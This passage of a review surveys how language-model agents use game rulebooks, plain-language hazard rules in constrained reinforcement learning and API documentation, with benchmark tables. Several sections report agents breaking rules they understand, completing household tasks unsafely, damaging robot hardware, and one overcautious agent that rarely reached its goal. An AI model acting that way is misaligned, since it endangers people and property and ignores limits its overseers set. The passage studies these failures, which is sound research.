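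score = exp( (1/22) × [sum of ln(1 + sᵢ)] ) − 1

The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. Raising a success rate from 1% to 10% adds about 15 times as much to the sum as raising one from 80% to 90%. SPRING made stone tools and collected iron more than ten times as often as the trained learners, which rarely discovered the necessary steps by chance. But SPRING's figures come from only five trials, and DreamerV3 might have caught up if trained for more than a million steps.

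### How much of SPRING's success came from the paper?

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the notes, then restored them and changed the questions instead.

| What GPT-4 received | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full notes and the nine linked questions | 12.3 |
| The same, but without the rule that a wooden pickaxe needs a nearby crafting table | 9.4 |
| Only the actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
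| No notes | 0.5 |
| Full notes and a prompt to think step by step | 7.3 |
| Full notes and all nine questions in a plain list | 4.3 |
| Full notes and only the final question | 2.4 |

The 11.8-point difference between full notes and no notes probably overstates how much the model learned about the game from the paper. The seventh question requires a choice from "the list of all actions", and that list seems to have come from the notes. Without it, GPT-4 may have been unable to identify the available commands, which would explain why it did worse than random play. A fairer estimate is 4.1 points, the gain from adding the rest of the paper to the list of actions. The experiment had no scrambled-text control.

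GPT-4's training data may also have included something about Crafter. Wu and colleagues state that the game appeared after the data ended, but both dates fall in September 2021. More importantly, the data surely covered Minecraft, where players also use crafting tables. This may have helped when the researchers deleted the crafting-table rule. The agent lost time trying to make a pickaxe and then a sword, but each failed attempt was evidence that its notes were incomplete, and it eventually guessed what was missing.

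*AgentKit* (2024) points out that the paper also omits many crucial details of the game, since it was never meant as a manual. SPRING never placed a stone on the ground, an easy achievement that agents often reach by acting at random, because the paper doesn't describe it as useful. Like the children who had watched a lesson about a toy, the agent explored less beyond what the text covered.

The last three rows of the table show that having the right information wasn't enough. With the questions in a plain list, GPT-4 might correctly answer that it needed a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone ahead, then fail to use that answer when choosing an action. The linked questions made it check the requirements just before acting. They were also expensive, at six cents each and up to $270 for a game of 500 moves.

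### Turning a rulebook into a program

SPRING reasons about the rules in words at every move. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the rules into a Python program once, before play. The program, which they call a code world model, is a playable copy of the game, with functions that list the legal moves, update the position after a move, and determine when the game is over and who has won.

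The agent first plays five games at random and records every position and move. The language model receives these records with the written rules and writes a first version of the program. Software then turns each recorded move into tests. In tic-tac-toe, a test might put an X in the centre and check that the program produces the same board as the real game and gives the next turn to O. If the program doesn't change turns, the test fails, and the model receives the error message and writes a fix.

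Repairs can make a program worse, so the system keeps many versions. It usually repairs a version that passes many tests, but sometimes tries one it has seldom repaired. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 calls to the language model. To choose a move in a real match, the agent runs 1,000 simulations in the finished program, using the same kind of Monte-Carlo search as the Civilization player.

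For the five games without hidden information, the average number of calls to the model ranged from 2 to 17. The programs then predicted at least 99.9% of 10,000 new moves correctly, including in two games the researchers had invented so that the model couldn't remember them.

Lehrach and colleagues then matched the agent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Each row below covers 200 matches, and a player forfeits if it doesn't give a legal move in time.

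| Game | Invented for the study? | Agent's wins | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Draws | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 200 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Backgammon | No | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | Yes | 182 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Chess variant | Yes | 200 | 189 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (hidden information) | Yes | 166 | 16 | 8 | 26 |
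| Hand of War (hidden information) | Yes | 68 | 16 | 14 | 118 |

The agent's perfect records in backgammon and the chess variant are little evidence that it planned well, because Gemini lost nearly all of those games by forfeit. The results in Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are much better evidence. Both players had the same rules and the same five recorded games, so the experiment compares two ways of using a text and doesn't measure how much the text itself helped.

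Even a fairly low rate of illegal moves will usually spoil a long game. Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, reports that a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose legal moves about 84% of the time in a chess test. If each move is independent, its chance of making 20 legal moves in a row is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. For games that are too complicated to copy in full, Murphy, who also worked on code world models, describes a simpler approach in which the language model still chooses the moves but also writes a program that checks whether each one is legal. With these checkers, Flash made only legal moves in tests of 145 games, and it beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

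### When the program has the rules wrong

Hidden information makes the translation harder. In a card game, the agent also needs a function that estimates the opponent's cards from what the agent has seen. In Hand of War, 50 of the agent's 118 losses were forfeits, so its program sometimes misidentified the available actions or crashed.

The method failed on gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. The model used all 500 calls without producing a correct program. Lehrach and colleagues give the program's accuracy on new moves as 79% in their text but 75% in a table. The agent still beat Gemini, but only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. Against a search program that used the real game's code, the agent forfeited 94% of the games.

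A program can also pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests check only situations that came up in the recorded games. Unlike the Civilization player, which searched in the real game, this agent searches in the language model's interpretation of the rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that, because of rare rules, accuracy on random games doesn't show that a program is good enough to play with.

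Suppose a special capture is possible in one of every 1,000 positions in random play, and the five recorded games contain 200 positions in total. The chance that none of them allows the capture is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so a program that omits the rule will probably pass every test. But a skilled opponent may steer towards this capture, and the agent's search will not include it. Tests written from the rulebook, with at least one for each rule, would be a better check than more random games.

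### An agent that writes its own rulebook

The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) plays first and writes the rules afterwards. It uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and starts with only a list of actions for three puzzle games. Every five games, it reviews what happened and revises a rulebook and a separate list of strategy tips. To choose an action, it uses the rulebook to predict the result of each possible one and picks the one with the best predicted result. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model's weights after wins and losses.

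After training, the agent won 54% of its games of Minesweeper, where players uncover squares while avoiding hidden mines. The same model without training won only 26%, even though it received the true rules. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid with holes in it, the trained agent won 97% of its games and the untrained model won 79%.

Only the agent that wrote its own rules was trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers didn't report a trained agent with the true rules, so these results don't show that rules learned from experience are better than a correct rulebook. Another of their experiments suggests that training explains much of the difference. They trained a model only on Frozen Lake, froze its weights, and let it write notes about Minesweeper. It won 47% of its games, so most of the improvement over 26% didn't require training its weights on Minesweeper.

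Writing and revising a rulebook seemed to help the agent. Without a rulebook, its Minesweeper results stayed poor throughout training, and with one that it never revised, they improved at first and then declined. But Minesweeper is well known, so the model may have remembered some of the rules it appeared to discover.

Wang and colleagues describe the rulebook as remarkably accurate, but it contains at least one mistake. It uses a dot for a covered square, and one line requires a winning board to have no dots left, but a winning board still has a dot over every mine. Another line gives the correct condition, which may be why the mistake did little harm. If the rulebook had been a program, testing it against a single recorded win would have exposed the error.

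### The wrong edition of Pokémon

A model can also rely on rules it remembers from training, without any supplied text. The remembered text may accurately describe a different version of the game. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives an example from independent developer Joel Zhang's project, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the 1990s game Pokémon Blue.

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the player's way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini decided several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

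A long search did little to correct the mistake, because failing to find something in one place is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. In an invented example, an agent is 95% sure that the tea exists and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of 50 places. After searching 10 of them without success, it should still believe in the tea with probability

(0.95 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

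After 40 places, the probability is still 0.79. An agent that doubts its memory earlier would save a lot of time. It could ask which edition the memory comes from, or try giving the guard something else.

Gemini's notes made it harder to recover from false beliefs. The software kept a list of goals and regularly summarised what had happened, so a false belief could spread to several parts of the text that the model read before each move. The *Gemini 2.5* report calls this "context poisoning". A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, but it was a poor check on such errors because it read the same notes and had the same training. The report lists this reviewer among the causes of fixation on false beliefs.

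For a second run, the prompt told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about events and the locations of items. This seems to have prevented several mix-ups between editions, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few important places. Two runs are too few to show which effect was larger. A guide to the right edition might have worked better, because it could have corrected the model's mistake about the tea without making it ignore everything else it knew.

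### Knowing a danger and walking into it

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that can take people years to master. The best model made only 1.57% progress in NetHack, where 100% means winning.

The researchers also asked seven models about common fatal mistakes in NetHack, in conversations separate from the game, and then checked whether each model avoided those mistakes when it played. The table shows the counts for the three dangers that came up for every model.

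| Danger | Models that knew to avoid it | How many of these did it anyway | Models that didn't know | How many of these did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Eating too much | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Leaving the dungeon from the first level | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". Models made the mistake in half the cases where they identified it as one, and in six of the seven where they didn't. Knowledge seems to have helped, although the numbers are small. The gap is clearest for rotten food, which all seven models identified as something to avoid but five ate. Most of the models that left the dungeon had not identified leaving as a mistake.

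A model that ate rotten food may have known that it was dangerous but failed to recognise that the food was rotten, so the mistake doesn't prove that it ignored what it knew. The models saw only their last 16 observations and could easily have lost track of how long a monster had been dead. It is harder to explain leaving the dungeon as a failure to recognise the situation.

The Pokémon and NetHack failures need different remedies. Gemini acted consistently on false information about the tea, so it needed a correction. GPT-4o, one of the models in *BALROG*, gave the right answer about rotten food but ate it anyway, so a page with the same warning would probably change little. Some models died from overeating although their prompt advised against it. A check immediately before the action is more promising. SPRING's nine questions and Murphy's programs that reject illegal moves both work this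 way.

### Do the models of late 2026 still need a guide?

The models tested in *BALROG* are now two years old, and language models have become much better at playing games since then. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 popular video games. Extra steps for planning and reflection helped the commercial models but did little for the openly available ones. One of the games was Slay the Spire, in which players build a deck of cards and fight their way up a tower. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

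Models have also begun to learn more from their own attempts. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* that GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game in about 24 hours for $571.

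None of these results shows whether a guide still helps a model that has probably read one in training. No published test seems to have compared a recent model's play on a well-known game with and without a guide. Two news reports from autumn 2026 describe agents that had help, but neither agent has a comparable run without it. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model used messages from the game's server and files of game data to clear the starting area for orcs in 40 minutes without dying. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week with guidance from Claude Opus 5 when it got stuck.

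A guide probably adds little when the model already remembers the relevant facts correctly. It should help more with details that are hard to remember exactly, such as the location of a particular character, and with games that differ from the version the model knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement in *DiG-bench* doesn't show how much a guide adds to what a model already remembers, because the model had no memory of those games' hidden rules.

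*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) includes games that would allow a better test. One of them, Pokémon Brown, looks and plays like Pokémon Red but has a different map. It also adds a Wood type and moves some existing Pokémon into it, so different attacks work against them. Researchers could give a model no guide, a guide to Brown, a guide to Red, or a scrambled guide. If the model did well with the guide to Brown but kept using Red's rules without it, the guide would be correcting the model's memory as well as adding to it. Programmers face the same problem when a software interface has changed since a model was trained.

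## Learning to obey hazard rules written in plain language

Read and Reward turned a manual's warnings into penalties of −5, which a large enough reward could outweigh. Some rules must hold no matter how much the agent could gain by breaking them. Constrained reinforcement learning handles these rules by giving the agent a limit as well as a reward. Researchers have taught agents to read the limit from an ordinary sentence, first in grid worlds and later in simulated homes and laboratories.

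### Rewards, costs and limits

A constrained agent has two totals to consider. One is the familiar reward, and the other is a cost, which goes up whenever the agent does something the rule restricts. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, let a sentence x determine both the cost c of each step and the limit h. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those for which the expected value of

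c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

is at most h(x). Unlike later rewards, later costs count in full here, so this sum is simply the number of restricted steps.

One common way to solve this problem, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes, is to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − h)

and to raise λ whenever the estimated cost is above the limit. λ works like a price that climbs until the agent stops overspending. Yang and colleagues instead used a method that first adjusts the policy to earn more reward, then moves it to the nearest policy that it estimates to be within the limit.

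The limit h applies to the average number of restricted steps per episode. If h is 1, an agent can take ten restricted steps in each of 10 episodes and still satisfy the limit, provided it takes none in the other 90. *Physical AI* points out that limits on expected cost therefore can't certify any single action. Limiting the average may be acceptable for wear on a robot's wheels, but not for mixing acid with chlorine.

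### HazardWorld's three kinds of rule

Yang and colleagues built a game called HazardWorld, in which the agent collects a ball worth 1 point, a box worth 2 and a key worth 3. Lava, water and grass cover parts of the grid, and each episode comes with one rule about them. Online workers wrote the rules as instructions to another person, and the researchers kept 984.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the agent must keep track of |
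|---|---|---|
| Budget | "The water should only be stepped on a max of 5 times." | How many times it has stepped on water |
| Distance | "There should always be at least 3 squares between you and water" | How far away the water is |
| Sequence | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." | Whether it has already stepped on grass |

A neural network called the constraint interpreter takes as input the sentence and the 7×7 grid of squares the agent can see. It produces a mask, which is a grid with a 1 on each restricted square and a 0 elsewhere, and predicts the limit h. For sequence rules, it has a memory, so the water squares can change from 0 to 1 after the agent steps on grass.

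A second network chooses the moves. It receives the view, the mask, the limit, and another grid in which each restricted square contains the number of restricted steps taken so far minus the limit.

The researchers trained the interpreter on 5,000 episodes of random play labeled with the correct masks and limits. The second network then learned from the game's rewards and true costs.

### One budget rule through an episode

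In an invented episode, the rule allows three steps on lava. The ball lies on open ground, a ring of lava one square wide surrounds the box, and a strip of lava two squares wide separates the agent from the key.

| What the agent does | Steps on lava so far | Number shown on each lava square | Points so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Takes the ball | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Crosses to the box and back | 2 | −1 | 3 |
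| Walks around the strip to the key | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Crossing the strip would have raised the total to four, one over the limit. If the direct route takes 4 moves, the detour takes 14 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the key is worth 2.88 by the direct route and 2.61 by the detour. The agent gives up 0.27 points of discounted reward to obey the rule.

A fixed penalty can't express this rule well. With a penalty of 1 per step on lava, fetching the box earns 2 points and loses 2, so the agent gains nothing by fetching it, although the rule allows it. A penalty of 0.5 would make the box worth fetching. But if there were no way around the strip, the agent would then also cross it to get the key, because the key is worth more than the two penalties.

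### How well the agents obeyed

The table shows the average reward and the average number of restricted steps per episode when the limit was zero. All the test sentences were new to the agents.

| Agent | Budget rules | Distance rules | Sequence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.0 points, 1.9 steps | 1.1 points, 0 steps | 5.1 points, 1.0 step |
| Same network, trained only for reward | 5.7 points, 8.0 steps | 5.1 points, 17.3 steps | 5.8 points, 2.5 steps |
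| Same network, fixed penalty | 0.3 points, 0.1 steps | 0.4 points, 0 steps | 0 points, 4.5 steps |
| Random moves | 1.2 points, 17.8 steps | 0.9 points, 19.1 steps | 1.1 points, 9.8 steps |

The full method made the best compromise between reward and safety with budget and sequence rules, but it still broke them. With distance rules it took no restricted steps, but it collected barely more reward than an agent moving at random. According to the paper's abstract, the method earned six to seven times the reward of several baselines. Those baselines can't include the agent trained only for reward, which earned more than the full method with every kind of rule.

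*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) shows the same problem with excessive caution in a small experiment. The agent inferred its rules from examples of safe and unsafe routes. The version built on a language model never entered a danger zone, but it reached the goal safely only 20% of the time. With a hand-written rule, the same model succeeded 90% of the time and averaged fewer than 0.1 violations per episode.

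Misreading the rules seems to explain only a minority of the agent's budget-rule violations in HazardWorld. When Yang and colleagues replaced the interpreter's output with the correct masks and limits, the agent took 1.5 forbidden steps per episode, compared with 1.9 when it relied on the interpreter. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

The interpreter labelled 96% of squares correctly for budget rules, 92% for sequence rules and 81% for distance rules. With 49 squares in view, it made about two, four and nine mistakes at a time, respectively. Distance rules are also harder to word clearly. One worker wrote that grass has an "explosion radius" of three and told the reader to stay at least that far away, so it is unclear whether a square exactly three steps away is safe.

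The researchers also tested the agents on Lavawall, a map where lava is the only hazard. With a limit of zero, the full method earned 3.7 points and took 2.9 forbidden steps, while the agent trained only for reward took 54.7. With a limit of four, the full method exceeded it by an average of 1.8 steps, although it had stayed 1.1 below the same limit in HazardWorld. Some of its obedience carried over to the new map, but not enough to keep it within the limit.

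Learning to read the rules also involved many dangerous steps, so this kind of training only makes sense in a simulator. If the 5,000 training episodes resembled the random play in the table, the agent stepped onto restricted ground about 89,000 times while collecting data for budget rules.

### Judging a whole course of action

Many rules concern combinations of steps that are harmless on their own, such as drinking and then driving. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to judge whether an agent's actions so far, taken together, violate a rule written as a sentence, so nobody has to label dangerous squares or write a separate cost function for each rule.

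An agent first acted at random, while a program used templates to write sentences describing the rules each run had broken. One neural network then turned each run into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each sentence. Training made the two lists similar when the run broke the rule and dissimilar when it didn't. It also taught the model to match the sentence to the moment of the violation rather than to earlier moments in the run. If the similarity passed a threshold, the model counted a violation and gave that step a cost of 1.

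A cost that arrives only at the last step doesn't tell the agent which earlier steps led there. A second part of the model therefore predicts a total cost for the rule and divides it among the steps before the violation:

predicted total ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c₍T−1₎

Here T is the step that breaks the rule. Steps that seem more relevant to the sentence can receive a larger share of the cost. For "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the model assigned little cost to a first step on grass but more to the later steps on lava, after which stepping on grass would break the rule. For a rule that allowed eight touches of lava, it assigned the eighth touch the highest cost of any permitted step, because one more would break the rule.

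Dong and colleagues compared these learned costs with hand-written ones, which gave a cost of 1 only when a violation occurred. They used three constrained learning algorithms in a version of HazardWorld and in a robot navigation task. Episodes ended at the first violation.

| Task and algorithm | Violation rate, learned costs | Violation rate, hand-written costs | Reward, learned costs | Reward, hand-written costs |
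|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 28% | 61% | 2.70 | 2.71 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 28% | 40% | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 48% | 58% | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 19% | 26% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 11% | 35% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 10% | 41% | 0.02 | −0.63 |

An agent that ignored the rules violated them in 88% of grid episodes and 32% of robot episodes. The learned costs lowered violations in every comparison without lowering reward, but the remaining violation rates of 10% to 48% are far too high for dangerous tasks.

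Most of the model's advantage seems to come from spreading costs over earlier steps, so these results don't show that it understands the rules better than the people who wrote the cost functions. Without this spreading, violations in the grid rose from 28% to 56% with PPO-Lagrangian and from 28% to 52% with CPPO-PID, both worse than the 40% for hand-written costs. A fairer comparison would spread the hand-written costs too.

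### When the agent's own count looks clean

During tests, HazardWorld's agent counts its restricted steps using its own mask, so the count can miss violations caused by misreading the rule. Suppose a rule limits steps on lava. If the interpreter mistakes lava for water, the agent avoids water, walks on lava without limit, and records no violations. If the interpreter identifies lava correctly but reads the limit as five when the real limit is lower, the agent can take five steps on lava and still appear to be within the limit.

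HazardWorld trains the agent with true costs, which gives it some chance to learn to compensate for misreading a rule. Dong's method uses predicted costs instead, so a misreading becomes part of what the agent optimises. On test runs, its model detected 98% of violations, and about 19% of its alarms were false. False alarms make an agent too cautious, and missed violations can teach it that a forbidden route is safe.

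A 2% miss rate can also understate the danger, because the agent searches for routes with high reward and few predicted violations. Suppose 500 of 1,000 possible routes break a rule, and the model misses ten of them. If forbidden shortcuts earn the most reward, the highest-reward route that the model accepts may well be one of those ten. Dong and colleagues presumably used the hand-written checks to score both versions, since the model's own scores would leave out the violations it missed.

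One possible remedy is to keep correcting the cost model as the agent's behaviour changes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the cost model learns from preference judgements about the agent's behaviour, with 18,000 used before the agent is trained and another 2,000 saved for corrections during training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which a model trained on images and text supplies danger scores as an extra training signal, but the environment's own cost defines the limit. This requires measuring the real cost, which often isn't possible when the rule exists only as text.

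### Language-model agents in homes

Language models already contain knowledge of what lava and hot stoves are, so tests focus more on whether a written rule changes their behavior. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 161 simulated household tasks with 388 hazards, such as a bottle of oil on a stove. It checked each safety condition at the moment it mattered, so an agent that put an apple on a dirty plate and then cleaned the plate failed, even though everything looked fine at the end.

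The agents received a general reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to list the risks before planning, or the exact safety conditions for the task. The table gives results for two of the larger openly available models.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: tasks completed | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: completed safely | InternVL3-78B: tasks completed | InternVL3-78B: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 66.5% | 27.3% | 71.4% | 32.3% |
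| List the risks first | 49.1% | 29.8% | 52.2% | 28.0% |
| Exact safety conditions | 57.1% | 45.3% | 72.0% | 42.2% |

When asked to be cautious without being told what to be careful about, both models completed many fewer tasks, and safe completion improved little. Giving them the exact conditions improved safe completion much more and didn't reduce InternVL3's overall success. Similarly, listing risks reduced GPT-4o's task success from 81.3% to 53.8% and left its safe success at 33.8%, but giving it the exact conditions raised safe success to 67.5%.

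Written rules may help most with precautions that agents must take before they act. With only the general reminder, GPT-4o met 82% of the conditions that applied after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but 17% of those that applied before one, such as moving the oil.

These gains are probably close to the best that text could achieve in these tasks, because the agents received the exact conditions that the researchers used for scoring. A household manual would contain a more general rule about flammable things, and the agent would have to notice that the rule applied to the bottle. The researchers also didn't test the agents without any reminder, so the results can't show how much the general reminder helped.

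More capable models don't necessarily behave more safely. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 completed more household and robot tasks than the other models in its group, but in 41% of its runs it completed the task unsafely. Newer models, too, can fail to follow rules they understand. *ICLWorld* (2026) gave agents a user's rules for computer and robot tasks, not all of them about hazards. In tests where a video conveyed the rule, the agents correctly identified it but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases. Without the rules, success was at most 8.1% on the computer tasks and zero on the robot tasks, so the agents needed the information.

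### Turning laboratory rules into guards

Software can check each action against a rule instead of relying on the agent to remember it. *RoboSafe* (2025) used such checks on household agents facing hazards that depend on the order of steps. Without the checks, the agents produced safe plans for 10% of tasks and completed 8%. The checks more than tripled performance, partly by making the agents carry out safety steps they had left out.

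*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) converts written laboratory rules into similar checks for simulated robots. The system reads a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, a common form of pool chlorine, and extracts the two substances, the actions to watch (pouring, transferring and mixing) and the response (block the action). Software then compares every proposed action with the contents of the containers. This check doesn't use a language model, so it applies even if the agent overlooks the rule or finds a reason to ignore it.

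Reading the rules is still the difficult part. The best version recovered the exact condition only 23% of the time when the rules came from a type of source it hadn't seen in training. Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of its runs, compared with 39.5% for an untrained version of the reader. Both systems had the checks, so the difference measures the effect of reading the rules better, not the effect of adding the checks, as the abstract presents it.

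In a separate test that replayed 70 dangerous situations, the system caught 41 using its own readings of the rules and 54 using correct readings supplied by people. Misreading therefore accounts for 13 of the 29 misses. The system missed the other 16 even with correct readings because they involved hazards, such as heat from a chemical reaction, that the software could not represent.

The guards didn't reduce task success in the main simulation. In one task that involved heating a liquid, success rose from 33% to 47%, though results varied a lot between runs. The reported 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode may be too low, because the guards themselves recorded them. Like HazardWorld's agent, a guard that misread a rule would have allowed the action and logged nothing.

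In a smaller pouring test, scored after the runs, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. *LabGuard* calls this scoring independent but says in its appendix that the scorer also used checks compiled from the rules, so it may have missed some of the same violations.

Such mistakes are more serious on physical robots. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), researchers had a leading AI model directly control a robot's hand, but stopped the trials on real robots after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

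## API documentation: new interfaces, familiar interfaces and a misleading page

Agents that do office work mostly act by sending requests to other programs, such as a calendar or a file-storage service. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Its documentation lists those requests, the information each one needs and the reply to expect. For example, the file-storage service Box lets a program create a folder by sending a request to an address ending in "/folders". Programmers call these addresses endpoints.

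Companies keep changing their APIs, so a model can accurately remember an interface from its training data and still call it wrongly. Gemini made a similar mistake when it searched Pokémon Blue for an item from a later edition.

### Remembering last year's interface

The scientific library SciPy dropped `scipy.histogram`, and programmers now call `numpy.histogram`. A model trained on many examples of the old call will tend to write it, and its code gives no sign that the call is out of date. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API calls were deprecated, meaning that the library's maintainers advise against them and may remove them. Correcting one such call doesn't remove the old knowledge from the model, so it can make the mistake again.

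Giving a model the new documentation helps, but it doesn't reliably override what the model remembers. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write short programs using 270 functions that had been added, changed or deprecated since the models were trained. Of the programs that adopted the change, 43% ran when the model had only a brief description of it, and 66% ran when the model also had the full documentation. Asking the models to reason about the documentation and check their code against it added about 11 points. When a model didn't adopt the change, it used the old interface in 16% of cases. The models tested, which include CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are old by now, and current ones would probably do better.

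### Gorilla and the wrong page

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that documentation could correct such mistakes. They collected 1,645 API calls for loading machine-learning models, wrote a documentation record for each, and asked language models to choose the right call for a request such as turning recorded speech into text. The table shows GPT-4's results on Torch Hub, one of the three collections.

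| Documentation supplied to GPT-4 | Correct call | Invented call | Real but wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 36.6% | 24.7% |
| One page found by keyword search | 35.5% | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| The correct page | 66.1% | 0.5% | 33.3% |

Providing the correct page almost eliminated invented calls. Providing a page found by keyword search, often the wrong one, also made them much rarer, but GPT-4 then made real calls that didn't suit the request, and its accuracy fell slightly. This is arguably a worse mistake, because a real call may run and do the wrong thing, whereas an invented one fails at once.

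Patil and colleagues also trained their own small model to use the documentation pages it received. When they edited a page to recommend a larger version of an image-processing model, the small model's answer changed to match. They gave examples of this but did not measure how often it worked.

### Comparing the system before and after

In these tests a model only had to write code, often a single call. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, tested whole tasks on working copies of four services: Box, the messaging service Slack, the project-management tool Linear, and Google Calendar. Their 224 tasks need at least five requests on average, and the longest needs 24. Nine models from 2025 attempted every task three times under each of three conditions:

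- no documentation, only the service's name and web address
- the documentation for the service in question
- the documentation for all four services, about 22,300 tokens (word fragments) in total

To score a run, software copies every table in the service's database before the agent starts and again when it stops. It then lists the records the agent added, deleted or changed. The task's author has specified which changes should appear. Any other change, apart from harmless ones such as new timestamps, counts as a side effect and reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

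In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. The expected result is one deleted file and one changed file. An agent that does both correctly but also renames the folder fails, because the renamed folder is listed as an additional change.

Pysklo and colleagues report a pass rate and a weighted score for each condition. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the agent makes every required change and causes no side effects. The weighted score gives credit for each required change the agent makes, but only in runs without side effects, so a task with ten required changes counts ten times as much as a task with one.

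| Service | Pass rate, relevant documentation | Pass rate, all documentation | Weighted score, relevant documentation | Weighted score, all documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | +14.0 | +14.8 | +10.0 | +7.6 |
| Google Calendar | +8.4 | +7.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Linear | +6.3 | +4.1 | +1.7 | −4.0 |
| Slack | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| Overall | +7.0 | +6.8 | +2.4 | +0.2 |

All figures are point differences from results without documentation. The overall 7.0-point gain in pass rate is solid, with a margin of 2.3 points either way. The 2.4-point gain in weighted score is uncertain, because the researchers put the probability that the true effect is positive at only 73%.

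The two measures can diverge if documentation helps mainly with short tasks. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with one required change each and one task with ten. Without documentation, an agent passes four short tasks and the long one, for a pass rate of 45% and a score of 14 out of 20. With documentation, it passes eight short tasks but makes only half the changes in the long one, so its pass rate rises to 73% while its score falls to 13. Pysklo and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results.

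### What irrelevant pages did on Linear

Adding the other three services' documentation to Linear's own lowered the weighted score on Linear by 5.7 points. Six of the nine models then scored 2.2 to 14.9 points lower than they had with no documentation. The researchers think irrelevant pages competed with the relevant ones for the models' attention.

The effect varied. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 9.2 points on Linear with all the documentation, and the average pass rate on Linear still rose. The volume of extra pages doesn't fully explain the effect either, because Linear's pages made up more of the total than Box's or Slack's, yet the extra pages lowered scores on those two services by only 2.4 and 2.0 points. Linear may have been affected more because it expects queries in a language called GraphQL, while the other three services mostly have a separate address for each operation. The irrelevant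 pages may therefore have encouraged the wrong style of request as well as taking up space.

### The Box Hub experiment

Box gained more from documentation than any other service, and the timing of a new feature helps explain why. In July 2025, after the training data for most of the nine models ended, Box introduced an API for hubs, which are shared collections of files. Its interface for ordinary files and folders is much older, and the models' training data probably included plenty of examples of it. This created a natural experiment in which the same models used Box with and without documentation, but had learned only part of its interface in training.

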